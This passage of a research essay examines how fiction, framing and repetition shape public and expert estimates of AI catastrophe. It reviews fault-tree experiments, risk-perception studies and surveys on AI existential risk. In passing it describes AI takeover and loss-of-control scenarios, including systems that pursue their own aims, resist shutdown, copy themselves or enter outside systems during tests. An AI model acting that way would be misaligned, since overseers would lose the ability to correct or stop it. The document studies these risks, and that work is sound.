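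People who saw the full tree attributed 7.8% of failures to "all other problems" and another 39% to the starting system, the ignition and mischief. When those three branches were missing, "all other problems" should have received 46.8%. It received only about twice the original 7.8%, and people assigned most of the missing share to the causes still listed. Professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience, did almost as badly. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

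Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People may not think of the missing causes. They may be unsure which category a cause belongs to, and count a broken starter motor as battery trouble. Or they may trust that whoever drew the tree listed everything important. Russo and Kolzow concluded that failing to think of causes is a broad threat to estimates of likelihood, and that uncertainty about categories can make it worse.

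The running example about losing control of AI covers only one kind of catastrophe, in which a system's aims diverge from those its makers intended. A system that does exactly what a dictator wants could also cause a catastrophe. So could a long series of sensible decisions to automate one service after another, until nobody knows how to run the power grid or the food supply without AI and the systems begin to fail together. This last scenario would be hard to make into an exciting film because it has no villain and no moment when somebody could shut everything down.

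Suppose a forecaster assigns 4.8% to the running example and 0.5% to all other AI catastrophes. In the car experiment, participants gave "all other problems" about a third of the share it should have had. If the forecaster made an error of the same size, the 0.5% should be 1.5%, which would raise the total from 5.3% to 6.3%. This is only an illustration, because the car experiment concerned shares of known failures, not the probability of an unprecedented event.

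Slovic and colleagues also report that people judged a branch about as important when it was merely mentioned as when it was shown in full detail. A list of AI threats could therefore include gradual dependence in a few words, without a story as vivid as *Terminator*. How the list divides the threats matters more. People attributed about 30% more failures to the same set of problems when it appeared as two branches instead of one, in line with the subadditivity that support theory describes. A list with five kinds of robot uprising and one entry for all slow threats would shift people's judgments towards uprisings.

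People similarly neglect undramatic events when they judge causes of death. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues found in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978) that people exaggerated the frequency of some causes and underestimated others that were equally common. As Slovic and colleagues recount, people thought accidents killed as many Americans as diseases did, although diseases killed about 15 times as many. They also thought homicide was about as common a cause of death as stroke, which killed about 11 times as many people.

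Combs and Slovic then examined a year of coverage in two newspapers. Diseases killed almost 100 times as many people as homicides, but the papers carried about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease. Even after the analysis accounted for how common each cause was, people's estimates of deaths from each cause correlated strongly with the number of deaths each paper reported (0.89 and 0.85). The coverage may have misled readers, or editors may have printed what readers already cared about.

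Bostrom's good-story bias would also lead people to neglect catastrophes that make dull plots. The forum post *Beware the science fiction bias in predictions of the future* uses *Contagion*, a 2011 film about a pandemic, to show how plots differ from real events. The film's virus kills 25% to 30% of people in every age group, often within two days of infection. Covid-19 was much slower and killed a far smaller share of the people it infected. The post recommends being extra sceptical of a prediction that would make a good film, would make life interesting, and is due within a few decades.

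Losing control of AI by 2040 fits all three descriptions. But Covid-19 also shows why the rule is not enough on its own. It killed millions of people despite being a duller story than *Contagion*. A forecaster in 2011 who lowered their probability for the film's plot, but did not raise it for a milder and more ordinary pandemic, would have been no better prepared.

There is good evidence that people, including experienced professionals, give too little weight to causes that a list leaves out. Applying this to AI is an inference, though the interviews in Budapest fit it. When the students described bad futures, they mostly described uprisings and collapses. They said much less about biased algorithms, lost jobs and misinformation, especially in the earlier interviews. But they had been asked for a very negative future, which may explain their answers better than a belief that the slower harms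 are unlikely.

### Truer but less shocking

Repetition can make people believe in a harm more but mind it less. Pillai, Fazio and Effron tested this outside the laboratory in *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*. For 15 days, they texted American participants five news headlines a day. Some were false reports of corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. On the sixteenth day, participants rated eight of these false headlines and eight new ones from 0 to 100. The final sample was 607 people.

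The average truth rating was 47.33 for new headlines and 51.12 for repeated ones. The average rating of how unethical the behaviour was fell from 80.85 to 79.40 with repetition. Early repetitions had the largest effect on both ratings. Based on the curves Pillai and colleagues fitted, a headline seen 16 times would seem about 4.1 points truer than one seen once, and the behaviour about 2.2 points less unethical.

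Repeated headlines made participants less angry, which accounted for about two-thirds of the drop in condemnation in a statistical model. The impression that such behaviour was less unusual accounted for a smaller part. Pillai and colleagues did not manipulate anger separately, so the model can't prove that less anger caused the milder judgments. The main result is better supported, because Effron (2022), in *The Moral Repetition Effect*, also found milder judgments of repeated wrongdoing across seven experiments with 3,301 participants. The effect is small, however, and participants still rated even the repeated wrongdoings close to 80 out of 100.

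In these experiments, people judged misconduct, which resembles only part of an AI threat scenario. People who repeatedly read that AI companies neglect safety might believe it more but be less outraged by it. The experiments did not test whether repetition also reduces concern about losing control of AI, which could happen without anyone acting maliciously.

Researchers should not infer how likely people think a threat is from how much it concerns them, because the two can move in opposite directions. Viewers of *The Day After Tomorrow* became more concerned on average but judged climate change less likely to affect them. People who saw repeated headlines about wrongdoing believed the reports more but condemned the behaviour less. Suppose that a person's worry about AI is proportional to the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by how bad it feels on a scale from 0 to 100. If repetition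 raises the probability they assign from 5% to 6% but lowers the feeling from 80 to 60, the product falls from 4.0 to 3.6. A researcher who asked only "How worried are you about AI?" would record a 10% decline, although the person's probability estimate had risen by a fifth.

### Hazards people live with

People's attitudes to a hazard depend on more than how many deaths it causes. Slovic and colleagues also list familiarity, whether people choose the risk, whether they can control it, and whether it could kill many at once. Known hazards often worry people less than unknown ones. In questionnaires from the 1970s, people dreaded nuclear power more than almost any other technology. Diagnostic X-rays carry similar radiation risks, yet people did not dread them in the same way and often underestimated their danger.

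This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity. Slovic and colleagues suggest that people associated nuclear power with nuclear weapons, and so saw its risks as uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic. Those associations are familiar too. Patients knew X-rays from experience, whereas most people knew reactor disasters only from news, films and images of war. Experience with a technology may therefore calm people, while familiar stories about it may alarm them. Many people have now both used AI and heard stories about it.

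Years of harmless use feel reassuring, but they can be weak evidence about rare accidents. Slovic and colleagues give the example of driving, where a disabling injury occurred about once in every 100,000 trips. The chance of at least one such injury in a lifetime of 40,000 trips is:

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^40,000 ≈ 0.33

A driver who has made 1,000 trips without injury has learned very little about the danger of driving, because 99% of drivers would have the same record at this level of risk. In a pilot study, people who considered the lifetime risk favoured seat belts more than people who considered the risk of a single trip. A thousand harmless conversations with a chatbot are even weaker evidence about the running example, which concerns a much more capable system.

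Familiarity with small losses can also limit the losses people think possible. Slovic and colleagues quote Kates, who studied people living on flood plains and found that recent floods seemed to limit how large a loss managers thought they should worry about. People who know AI mainly through its invented citations and clumsy pictures might similarly limit the harm they worry about, but this is an analogy.

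The Budapest interviews suggest that direct experience of AI affects people's views in different ways. Students in the later group had often used ChatGPT or similar tools, and relied less on films when they talked about the future. Some felt that using AI had shown them how much science fiction exaggerates. Others thought the fears in the films had become more reasonable because a program could already converse fluently.

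Fiction may make a technology less unsettling. In an experiment by Appel and co-authors, people who watched a film with a humanoid robot in a main role had a clearer understanding of humanoid robots than people who watched a different film. The researchers argue that science fiction gives meaning to technologies that people would otherwise find disconcerting. Like the research on X-rays, this is better evidence about how much people worry about a threat than about how likely they think it is.

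### The dispute over AI risk's fictional origins

Some critics think science fiction has inflated specialists' estimates of AI risk as well as the public's fears. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) argues that novels and films have inspired several generations of engineers and can make ideas seem established whether or not they are sound. Grba thinks science fiction can supply metaphors for thought experiments but not valid forecasts, because its writers aim to entertain. Grba also argues that Bostrom's work on existential risk is full of science-fiction tropes, and that the technology industry has helped spread such speculation.

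In Grba's account, fiction and technology influence each other. The mathematician John von Neumann considered the idea of runaway AI in the 1940s and rejected it. Two decades later, the wartime codebreaker Jack Good set out a model in which machines improve themselves until they far exceed human intelligence. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, later helped turn this into the idea of a technological singularity.

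The usual reply to the critics is that an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. Grba also makes objections that don't depend on origins. One is that Bostrom assumes superintelligence is possible without explaining how it would arise, which bears on the first claim in the running example. Another is that software built to pursue a fixed goal has no reason to adopt domination as its ultimate purpose. This bears on the second claim but doesn't refute it, because that claim requires only that the system's aims differ from the intended ones. The system in Ingrid's story, for example, aims to continue its experiments, not to rule anyone. Deciding between these positions requires evidence about how AI systems acquire aims, which the history of film can't provide.

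The origin of other people's beliefs still affects how much weight to give them. If a thousand people fear AI because they saw the same film, their agreement is no stronger evidence than the film itself. If screenwriters would have made *Terminator* whether or not the threat was real, the film is no reason to raise or lower an estimate. Someone who reached 4.8% by weighing the four claims, and then halved the odds because the conclusion sounded like *Terminator*, would end up at 2.5%. Halving the odds would be right only if such films were twice as likely to exist if the threat was unreal as if it was real.

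Lowering an estimate makes sense when a story has inflated it. The reader who gave the four claims 15% after reading about Ingrid may need to do this, and so may a forecaster whose probabilities for the separate steps came from films. Bostrom's correction for good-story bias applies in such cases. Applying it to an estimate that fiction didn't influence would introduce the opposite bias.

Real events can also come to resemble the films. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment describes incidents in which its models entered real outside systems during tests. Incidents like these are evidence about AI as well as material for new stories.

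## Experiments on public belief in AI risk

Several studies have used AI risk as their subject. None fully measures the effect of presentation, because each lacks randomly assigned groups, different versions of the same argument, or a question about probability.

### News about catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group saw five headlines with short opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups saw five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group saw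 none.

People who saw the existential headlines rated AI as more capable of causing existential harm than the control group did. On a scale from 1 to 5, the difference was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. A difference of 0.25 is equivalent to a quarter of the participants giving a rating one point higher and the rest not changing theirs. The third experiment also used a scale from 1 to 10, where the difference was 0.31 points, or about 3% of the scale's range, compared with 6% on the shorter scale. That result was no longer significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

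The question behind these figures asked how likely it was that AI would cause each harm or be capable of causing it. A person can think AI capable of something that they don't expect it to do, so the figures don't measure a change in how likely people thought the harms were. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this problem after the first experiment and added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how serious it would be. For those questions, the main text of their article gives the effect of the existential headlines only on views of immediate harms, and those results were inconsistent.

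The existential headlines did not reliably distract people from immediate harms. In the first experiment, they even raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points, perhaps because people took them as news about how powerful AI is in general. In the third experiment, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had seen.

Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would read different content in the same style. A test of storytelling would need to present the same content in different styles. Some of the rise in concern may have been justified, since a headline reporting that AI researchers fear extinction, for example, would give a reader who didn't know this a reason to be more concerned.

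Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an experiment for a master's dissertation at Oxford that varied the tone of articles about AI risk. It randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article about how advanced AI could lead to catastrophe. One article covered only the risks, one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope. The fearful article raised ratings of existential risk the most, and estimates of its likelihood within five and ten years showed the same pattern. In the control group, 2% of people called the risk "extremely high", compared with 9% of those who read the fearful article.

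Fear seemed to account for much of the difference, but the hopeful article also gave its readers reasons to expect a better outcome, which may have lowered their estimates. Readers also found the fearful article less credible, which partly offset its effect, much as suspicion of a speaker's motives can offset the effect of repetition. Johanna advises caution because the dissertation tested many things without firm hypotheses.

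### An audience before and after a talk

In March 2026, about 180 people attended a Harvard event on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares spent about 13 minutes summarizing the case that advanced AI could cause extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

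*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports an anonymous survey in which 89 pairs of answers from before and after the event could be matched. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power if AI companies went largely unimpeded. That condition should raise the answers, because it removes one way people might prevent a catastrophe.

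The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. For an individual, that would be a shift of 0.26 in log-odds, the same as moving from 5% to 6.4%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which exaggerates the change. People chose among seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each, so the median could only jump from one midpoint to the next. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

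The change depended on how much people said they had previously heard or read about the arguments:

| Prior exposure | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

The remaining person had heard nothing before. The fall in worry among experts comes from two people, so it is not evidence that such events generally make experts less worried. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have learned more from the counterarguments, such as the idea that training on human writing helps language models understand human values.

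Newcomers may have changed their estimates most because they had the most to learn. Someone who has never heard why an AI system might resist being switched off can reasonably raise their estimate on hearing the reasons. But a vivid talk could produce the same pattern without giving good reasons. The first exposure may have the largest effect, as with repeated trivia, and Ashkinaze and colleagues found that personal stories tended to affect people more when the issue was unfamiliar. The survey asked about prior exposure only after the event, so people who had just learned a lot might have decided they had known little before, while others might have mistaken what they had just heard for something they already knew.

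People whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident, with a correlation of 0.29 between the two changes. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people were updating their beliefs. But a fluent speaker could also raise both, so the correlation doesn't show whether good arguments or good delivery caused the changes.

The event had no control group, such as one that heard the same arguments in a plainer form. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and half of the 180 people there are missing from the comparison. Some may have felt pressure to give a higher number after an hour with Soares, although anonymity should have reduced it. Soares, the speaker, and Kestin, who moderated the discussion, were also the study's two authors. Estimates rose after the event, but the survey doesn't show whether they rose too far.

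### An irrelevant argument as a control

A less formal poll shows how much a control can matter. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, AI Impacts, a research group known for surveying AI researchers, polled about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause extinction or a substantial loss of human power, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated again.

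In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% kept them the same. The average rise for the ten real arguments was about 1.3 percentage points. The eleventh was a dummy. AI Impacts introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Two of the real arguments did worse than the dummy at raising estimates, and readers found only two of them more compelling than it.

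So a person's second answer can differ from the first for reasons unrelated to the argument in between. People may forget their first answer, answer carelessly, or assume that the researcher expects a change. The poll was too rough to show how much of the 1.3 points came from such causes. We also can't use it to estimate how much of the rise at Harvard came from them, because the Harvard audience heard an hour of discussion and started from an average of about 50%, compared with 24% in the poll.

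Counterarguments had a clearer effect. In the first round, AI Impacts printed them below each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose on average. The Harvard audience heard counterarguments too, but Soares was there to answer them. Counterarguments are part of an argument's content, not its presentation, so a researcher who compares a story with a bare list of claims must include the same counterarguments in both.

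The argument from expert opinion raised estimates the least. Its readers learned that some experts gave extinction a substantial probability, such as 5%. A commenter suggested that readers moved towards the 5%, which for many meant lowering their estimates. This could be anchoring, as in the wheel of fortune experiment, but it could also be sensible, because someone who starts at 24% and learns that experts say 5% has a reason to lower their estimate.

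Arguments about ordinary human processes going out of control raised estimates more than arguments about dangerous new agents, which more closely resemble film plots. People might discount an argument that sounds like *Terminator*, or they might already have taken it into account. However, a dummy argument performed so well that the ranking may mean little.

### One victim or many

Tabi Ward led an experiment for an honours thesis that came closer to varying only how the story was told. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports the results for 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each person read one short story about a risk such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or the design of chemical weapons. One version of each story followed a single victim, and the other used statistics to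 describe the scale of the problem. The researchers tried to keep both versions the same in length and tone.

Every story increased concern about AI risks, and the stories about one victim increased it more than the others did. The difference was only 0.06 points on the researchers' scale (p = 0.016). In a statistical model, vividness accounted for 0.04 points of this difference, and the remaining 0.02 was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that vividness explains the effect. However, they varied the kind of victim and not vividness itself, and some people may have found the stories more vivid because they were more concerned.

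The post labels the two kinds of victim inconsistently. In the text, 1 stands for one identifiable victim and 2 for statistical victims, so the negative coefficient of −0.06 means that statistics produced less concern. A figure caption uses 0 and 1 instead, and describes the stories about identifiable victims as less vivid. The caption must have the direction wrong if vividness increases concern, as the researchers hold. The effect through vividness, −0.04, is the product of the effect of victim type on vividness and the effect of vividness on concern. If the second effect is positive, the first must be negative, so the statistical stories were the less vivid ones, which agrees with the rest of the post.

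The result is some evidence that how a problem is presented matters, because statistics about how many people it affects would normally be a better guide to its size than one person's case. But the two versions contained different information, and the study measured concern rather than probability judgments. A reader commenting on the post warned against aiming to raise concern unless people also come to understand something true, and one of the researchers accepted that the outcome measure was imprecise.

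Most of the stories were also about harms already reported in the news. The exception, a hypothetical story about a victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, was the most compelling. A story about extinction is harder to tell through one victim, though a writer can at least follow one witness, as in Ingrid's story.

### The same facts in different words

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, separated content from wording more carefully. They edited news articles and explanatory texts about language models or recommendation systems into two versions, one with anthropomorphic language, which describes machines as if they were human, and one without it. For example, the anthropomorphic version said nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them".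 Participants were Americans who read seven or eight pages and passed a comprehension test. After exclusions, 718 people had read one of these texts.

Before and after reading, participants said how far they agreed with statements about losing control of AI, including that people may be unable to turn off sufficiently advanced systems. They also answered questions about responsibility, work, safety testing and AI's effect on society. Hou and colleagues compared the changes in answers across versions using Bayes factors, which show how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. With both technologies combined, the data favoured little or no effect of wording on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including loss of control. For language models alone, the result on loss of control was inconclusive.

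A further 97 people read excerpts from articles warning of catastrophe. Afterwards they saw AI's effect on society as less positive and had less faith in safety testing, but the evidence on loss of control was again inconclusive. Hou and colleagues suggest that content may matter more than style. Their evidence is uneven, because they measured the effect of the warnings only by comparing answers before and after reading. The questions about control and safety testing differed between the two surveys, so some of the change in those answers could come from the questions. The comparison between wordings avoids this problem because both groups answered the same questions.

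Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing for a presentation effect, and it found almost none. But it tested only one feature of language, the verbs, in neutral texts without characters or a plot. A story differs from a list of claims in many other ways.

In the survey experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, pictures of menacing AIs had no overall effect on support for AI, but they may have mattered in combination with the text. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, note that support was highest when people saw friendly robots with a text about social progress, and lowest when they saw menacing AIs with a text about a Pandora's box. An image from a film may therefore strengthen a message that it matches, at least when people are asked whether they support AI.

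### What people say would make them act

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked which messages would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

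Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, and those about existential risk came last overall. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

A message can do poorly in such a comparison even if people believe it. Someone might think extinction is quite likely but see no point in a petition, or think it unlikely and still find the message moving. The method also measures only relative appeal, so one theme would come last even if all 18 messages made people more willing to act.

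Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction messages may be weak because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to relate to dangers outside their own experience. The researchers also think that films about killer robots and heroes may make an AI takeover seem like fantasy, which would be a science-fiction discount. They acknowledge that they are only inferring that these theories apply to AI, and the message test doesn't show which explanation is right.

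The test also varied the style of the messages, but style mattered less than theme. One message in a storytelling style, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, did badly enough to lower the average for the mental health theme. Stories about one victim increased concern in Ward's experiment, but a one-sentence message gives a reader little chance to become absorbed, and people who are more concerned about a victim don't necessarily want to contact a politician.

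### What the studies can say about inflation

The table compares what each study contributes to detecting inflated estimates.

| Study | What varied | What people reported | What it can say | What it cannot say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Content of headlines, in one style | Capability, likelihood and impact | Reading about catastrophe makes AI seem more capable of causing it | Whether the rise was excessive or came from storytelling |
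| Johanna | Tone and content together | Level of risk, likelihood, policy support | A fearful article raises estimates more than a hopeful one | Whether fear or the missing reassurance caused the difference |
| Kestin and Soares | Nothing; one audience before and after | Probability in ranges, confidence, priority | Estimates rose after an event, mostly among newcomers | Whether arguments, delivery or social pressure raised them |
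| AI Impacts | Argument, including an irrelevant one | Probability, how compelling the argument was | Estimates can move after an irrelevant argument | How a story compares with a plain version of the same argument |
| *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* | One victim or statistics | Concern | A single victim raises concern slightly more | Whether the harm seems more probable |
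| Hou and colleagues | Humanlike wording, with the same content | Agreement with statements | This wording has little or no immediate effect on most views | Whether a plot, characters or repeated exposure changes credence |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Theme and style of short messages | Which message would most prompt action | Extinction motivates people less than jobs or children | Whether people think extinction likely |

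## Experts and skilled forecasters of AI risk

Members of the public often first encounter the arguments about AI risk in an experiment. Specialists have usually encountered them many times, and superforecasters are used to putting numbers on uncertain events, so an argument's presentation should influence both groups less. The evidence about them comes mainly from tournaments and surveys, which show how much they disagree, but there are several possible explanations for this.

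### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Karger and colleagues describe, ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. They made forecasts alone, then compared reasons in teams and revised their answers. Because nobody could pay forecasters in 2100 for correctly predicting extinction, the organizers needed other rewards. The Forecasting Research Institute explains in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that it tried bonuses for participants who both wrote persuasive reasons and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

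The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, so the experts' odds were roughly eight times the superforecasters'. Participants who rated the risk from AI higher also tended to rate the risks from nuclear weapons and biological threats higher. Films about machines can't easily explain that pattern, but a general tendency to expect disaster could. The two groups disagreed most about AI, though, so something specific to AI must matter as well.

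Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger and colleagues find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as Bayes' theorem requires, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already thought, with little risk of embarrassment because the answers lay so far off. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts would be. A shared story could produce this pattern, since a story about 2100 can't be checked against events for decades. A consistent view that AI becomes dangerous only once it is far more capable could also produce it.

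The discussions may also have been too limited to persuade anyone. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement point out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One participant recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and said they had forgotten the question by the time it came.

About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. If people who already fear AI catastrophe are more likely to specialize in AI risk or join a tournament about it, the experts' median forecast would be high even if their work had taught them nothing about the risk.

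### Percentages, odds and definitions

The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed 912 graduates from the general public. When they answered in percentages, their median probability of human extinction from any cause was 5%. When they answered in odds and had examples of rare events to refer to, the median was about 1 in 15 million.

That is a difference of 13.6 in log-odds, whereas the Harvard audience moved by about 0.26 after an hour with Soares. The graduates' estimate was close to the tournament's domain experts' median of 6% for extinction from any cause when they answered in percentages, but about 150,000 times lower than the superforecasters' median of 1% when they answered in odds.

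The Institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the survey can't show which change mattered. Percentages may draw people towards the numbers from 1 to 99, while "1 in" encourages very small answers. The examples could also have lowered the answers by giving people tiny numbers to start from, much as Tversky and Kahneman's subjects started from the number on a wheel of fortune. One commenter proposed separating the two effects by pairing percentages with rare events, such as death by lightning, and odds with common ones, such as rolling a five. The result also doesn't show that 5% was too high, because the rare examples may have pulled people too low.

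The Institute did not repeat the comparison with experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. He or she guessed that it would be smaller in the tournament, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are fluent with probabilities. A reader replied that a smaller effect could still be large. If the format lowered experts' answers by a factor of only a thousand, 3% would become about 1 in 33,000.

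Wording does affect experts' answers to other questions about AI. In a 2023 survey of several thousand researchers, AI Impacts asked some when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could fully automate every occupation. The combined forecasts put the chance at 50% by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Since an occupation consists largely of tasks, the dates should have been close.

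Analysts can also misread a question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presents the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year series of surveys that began in 2025. The Institute had to revise the post and its underlying report because of an error in interpreting a question that asked for a metaprediction, a forecast of what other people will judge. Titotal, the critic of *AI 2027*, published an explanation of the error. A person may think an outcome unlikely and still expect a panel to declare that it has happened, so their answer to such a question can differ from their credence in the outcome.

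### Eight weeks of argument

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly absorbed the case for AI risk. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023 and reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, most of them recommended through the funder Open Philanthropy or the effective altruism community. Both groups read background material and debated whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. They debated online and in video calls, where each person had to summarize the other's view. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned group 31.

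The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. In log-odds, these changes are 0.18 and 0.29, so they are closer in size than they look in percentage points. Neither narrowed the gap much. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because of how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI, which they could have learned without the project.

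Changing a forecast only slightly isn't proof of stubbornness. A person's credence should equal the average of the credences they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Someone at 0.1% therefore can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever moving to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

When the project ended, each side could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side did. This is fairly good evidence that ignorance of the arguments was not the main cause of the gap. The project also provides weaker evidence against a large effect of repetition on careful readers. The sceptics were exposed to descriptions of AI catastrophe for weeks, and five of them raised their estimates for reasons other than correcting a typing error, while four lowered theirs. But they also saw counterarguments, and they judged claims as they read,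 a practice that nearly removes the repetition effect in trivia experiments. Rosenberg and colleagues had also chosen them for their low estimates and had no comparison group.

Both groups expected AI to surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. They therefore roughly agreed on the first claim in the running example, that somebody builds a highly capable system. They disagreed about how often such systems would develop dangerous goals, how well society would respond, and whether even a hostile AI could kill everyone. The last disagreement explains only part of the gap, because when the event was AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median was still 1% and the concerned group's 32%.

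Much of the remaining disagreement was about timing. The median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. The sceptics gave a 30% probability to a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. So the sceptics considered an AI disaster possible. Their answers resemble those of the Budapest students who thought the events of the films were plausible, but only in a century or two. Fiction may have led the students to place these events far in the future, whereas the sceptics gave reasons for their long timelines, such as the slow adoption of new technology and the weakness of robots.

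In the debate, a sceptic with the alias Blake argued that concerned participants found it much easier to envision catastrophic futures than benign ones, and that this inflated their probabilities of catastrophe. Blake was describing the availability heuristic. A concerned participant who summarized the sceptics' case listed the lack of a concrete story in which everybody dies as one of their reasons. If sceptics did reason that way, they were using the same heuristic, judging an event less likely because it was hard to imagine.

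The groups also broke the future into steps differently. Several sceptics said that many separate things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. A concerned participant replied that "non-extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The choice between these descriptions can determine the estimate. If extinction requires ten failures, each with a 70% chance given the ones before it, its probability is 0.7^10, or about 3%. If survival requires ten successes with the same chances, the probability of survival is about 3%. Neither description is wrong in itself, but a forecaster who has heard only one may not notice how much it affects their estimate.

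If evaluators found by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation, the median sceptic would have raised the probability of catastrophe tenfold, to 1%. The median sceptic gave such a finding a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. Rosenberg and colleagues trace this gap to a broader difference in outlook. The concerned group put more weight on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly.

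Each group also said that one of the most informative things it could learn by 2030 was whether its own peers had changed their minds. Deferring to trusted peers is reasonable, but it means members of a group share errors as well as knowledge.

### Acquaintance with AI safety

Most AI researchers have spent far less time on these arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) asked 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, about a tenth of those invited, how well they knew several ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Only 21% said they knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

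The people least familiar with these ideas were the least concerned. Those who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated (r = −0.23). Among people familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we could always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

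This learning explanation is as plausible here as it was for the newcomers at Harvard. But the correlation would also appear if specialists had heard the same threat scenarios so often that the scenarios seemed true, or if people who were already worried chose to read about AI safety. The correlation is weak, since an r of −0.23 accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

Two features of the survey make it even harder to choose between these explanations. First, respondents rated their own knowledge, so the scores mix what they already knew with how familiar the ideas felt. Second, safety researchers made up 9% of respondents, and most of them came from an AI safety fellowship programme. On a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, the safety researchers averaged 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. A small group that is both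 very familiar with the ideas and very concerned could produce much of the correlation on its own.

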